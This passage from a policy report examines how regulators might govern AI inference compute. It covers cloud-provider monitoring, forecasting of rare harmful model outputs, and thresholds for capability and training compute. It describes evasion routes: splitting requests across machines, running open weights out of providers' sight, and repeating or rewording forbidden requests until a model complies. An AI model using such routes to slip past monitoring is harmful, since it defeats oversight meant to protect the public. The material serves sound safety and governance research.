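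None of this works for open-weight models. Their weights are public, so anyone with suitable chips can run them without a provider counting the tokens. Caparelli Piochi would replace the declaration with a disclosure in the model's documentation, but a disclosure doesn't limit what users do. Ansari describes networks that split a single request among computers in different places. For models running on private machines, he concludes that regulators would have to control the chips instead.

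### What cloud providers could monitor

Goemans and colleagues discuss three ways for cloud providers to look for dangerous use. One is to check customers' identities, as banks do, though critics consider this incompatible with privacy rules.

Providers could also monitor content automatically. When a provider runs the model for its customers, software could keep and inspect particular logs only if a highly accurate classifier finds signs of a specific misuse, such as developing a pathogen. This is harder when customers rent chips to run their own models, or when their work is highly confidential. Monitoring in those cases might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it.

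The third option is to look for unusual patterns in how inference compute is used. It suits tasks that are prone to misuse and benefit greatly from more inference, such as searching code for security flaws. Goemans and colleagues doubt that such use will stand out enough for a provider to notice, and the low cost of AISI's runs supports that doubt.

They think the methods are most promising in combination. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are attackers, and a compute monitor flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It flags about 10,100 customers, fewer than 1% of whom are attackers. If a content classifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent, both methods flag about 181 of the same customers, 81 of whom are attackers. A provider could investigate 181 accounts, especially if it already knew that some belonged to verified security companies.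 Inference compute is useful here as one clue among several, but would make a poor legal threshold on its own.

The obstacles are partly legal and commercial. Goemans and colleagues mention privacy law, customer contracts, the need for cloud providers to coordinate and the cost of monitoring content. They say nobody has yet investigated the feasibility in depth. Ansari says that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR would permit enough monitoring for it to be effective.

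The technology is further along. Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verifying what a provider reports and seven for enforcing rules. He finds that major providers already use the technical basis for 15 of them. The least developed are mostly cryptographic and hardware methods that could prove which model produced an answer. Without such methods, a regulator largely has to trust the provider's own count.

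Ansari also considered how well the 20 mechanisms would work against different adversaries. He rated 13 adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, three against users with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs the model itself. These are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater checked his readiness ratings for seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The ratings suggest that monitoring works best when the provider is honest and the person misusing the model is not very capable.

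Methods that rely on compute patterns will also weaken over time. Ansari says the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold per year. If the inference needed for a dangerous task fell as quickly, a limit of 50 million tokens would have to drop to about 5.6 million within two years to catch the same task.

### Limits over a whole deployment

A deployment total would include all the inference that users run on a model after its release. The developer can measure this total if it alone serves the model, but if other companies also serve it, they would all have to report their figures.

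This total can be very large. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that inference accounted for 60% of its energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. But the total measures popularity at least as much as danger. If the model in the running example answered 300 million queries a day at 1,000 tokens each, it would reach a deployment limit of 10^25 FLOP in about five and a half months, even if people used it only for recipes and homework. A criminal group that made 1,000 hacking runs of 50 million tokens each would use 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit.

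### Rare harmful outputs

Deployment scale matters when a model gives harmful answers only very rarely. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 test queries and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 300,000 harmful answers, though the test result is also consistent with none.

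If a model gives no harmful answers in n tests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. To show that a billion queries would produce no more than three harmful answers on average, the developer would need about a billion tests without a harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without trying to get around its safety training. When the model chose the most likely token at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, as judged by another language model.

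Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small samples. For each query they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches, they expect that for large n:

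−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−d)

where c and d are constants. The formula has the same form as the one Brown and colleagues fitted to repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the sample and then extend the curve. In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 queries.

| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
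| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The developer might see no harmful answers in its test, but according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

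Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times larger than the samples, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. The test queries also came from the same source as the simulated deployment queries, so the results don't cover users who change their approach after a refusal. This matters because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a query's rate of harmful answers by orders of magnitude.

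Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure a rare rate for a given query. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version and then correct for the change:

estimated rate = average of h × (probability under original model / probability under unsafe version)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack unless the weights are open.

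### Why a hard task is different

A billion queries of 1,000 tokens each would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP on the model in the running example. So would 20,000 hacking runs of 50 million tokens each. The two uses would add the same amount to a deployment total, but they create different risks.

When a model produces a harmful output only rarely, every query is another chance of getting one, even if no user uses much compute or intends any harm. A hard task, however, needs sustained work on one problem, and other people's short queries contribute nothing to it. If a model needs at least 20 million tokens in a single run to break into a system, a billion separate queries of 1,000 tokens won't get it in.

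The remedies differ too. A rare harmful answer often comes from a model that has the information but usually refuses to give it, so better safeguards can make such answers rarer. A regulator could use the expected number of queries to decide how rare a failure the developer should test for. For the hard task, the regulator needs to know what the model can do with a lot of inference compute, however many people use it.

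The two risks overlap when one person keeps repeating a forbidden request. If the model complies once in 10,000 times, that person needs 10,000 attempts on average, or 10 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each. A deployment's total inference compute wouldn't reveal this, but a provider that monitored individual accounts might notice the repetition.

### Capability thresholds with a stated budget

A regulator could include an inference budget in a capability threshold instead of limiting how much inference compute people use. For example, it could require stronger safeguards for any model that completes a certain hacking task within 100 attempts of 50 million tokens each. Caparelli Piochi similarly proposes testing for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget available in deployment.

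The best argument for this approach is that it measures dangerous capability under conditions an attacker could reproduce. It doesn't require monitoring customers, and a user can't evade the threshold by splitting a task into many queries. Developers can also run the test before they publish a model's weights.

The main argument against it is that someone has to run an expensive test before the threshold can apply, and a low score means little unless the conditions in the previous section hold. Testing every small model this way would be impractical, so regulators would still need a way to choose which to test. Choosing the budget is also difficult, because a provider's largest setting for one call doesn't limit how many calls a user makes, and an open-weight model has no deployment maximum. The regulator would have to base the budget on what a realistic attacker could afford, and update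 it as prices fell.

### Rules for large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A law could define "large" by revenue or by spending on AI development. A revenue test would miss a company that raises $2 billion, spends it all on building models and has nothing to sell yet, but a spending test would cover it.

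The advantage of regulating the developer is that its duties can cover everything it builds, including a distilled model below the training threshold, a larger model kept for internal use and a new mode that uses more inference. Goemans and colleagues suggest, for instance, that company policies could require an extra review before deploying a model with extended reasoning. A company can't escape such duties by moving compute from training to inference, since total spending on both could count.

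However, a company's size doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous, so a large developer still has to test its models. The rule also wouldn't cover a small company that built a dangerous system by adding a good scaffold to someone else's open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues likewise say that regulating organisations works poorly for open-weight models and decentralised development. They also warn that licensing could protect established companies from competition, and that compliance could become a formality.

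According to an article in Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering another way to regulate developers. A self-regulatory organisation would write legally binding rules for all frontier developers. Companies could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that its rules would be stifling. Lawmakers would still have to choose whether to define a frontier developer by size, spending or training compute.

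### A lower training threshold

The simplest response is to keep counting training compute but lower the threshold by some margin, such as Heim and Koessler's factor of ten. Osogami describes similar reasoning for raising a threshold. If models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP have proved very safe, a regulator might tolerate models up to 10^25, assuming that a tenfold increase doesn't change the risk much. He thinks this assumption is reasonable for ordinary language models but weaker for agents that depend heavily on inference.

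A lower threshold keeps the practical advantages of counting training compute and doesn't require regulators to monitor anyone's queries. It also covers open-weight models, and the margin allows for capability gains from scaffolds as well as from more inference compute.

The margin might have to be very large, however. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute substitute for one order of magnitude of training compute, a tenfold margin covers a 25-fold increase in tokens. In the running example, the second evaluator used 500 times as many tokens as the first. Covering that increase would take about an 85-fold margin, if the same exchange rate held and the gains didn't plateau. The European threshold would fall to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, barely above the line the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Nearly every developer of such a model would then have the heavier duties,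 though most of their models might pose little danger even with a large inference budget.

Loose counting rules can also reduce the margin. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could omit substantial parts of their work if a rule counted only the end-to-end training run or excluded discarded branches of development. If a developer could leave out half its compute, a tenfold margin would become fivefold. The paper favours counting the training compute of teacher models used for distillation, which the European total leaves out.

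A regulator could reduce the burden of a lower threshold by attaching lighter duties to it. Developers between the old threshold and the new one might only have to notify the regulator and run a short capability test at a stated inference budget. They would take on the full set of duties only if the result was worrying.
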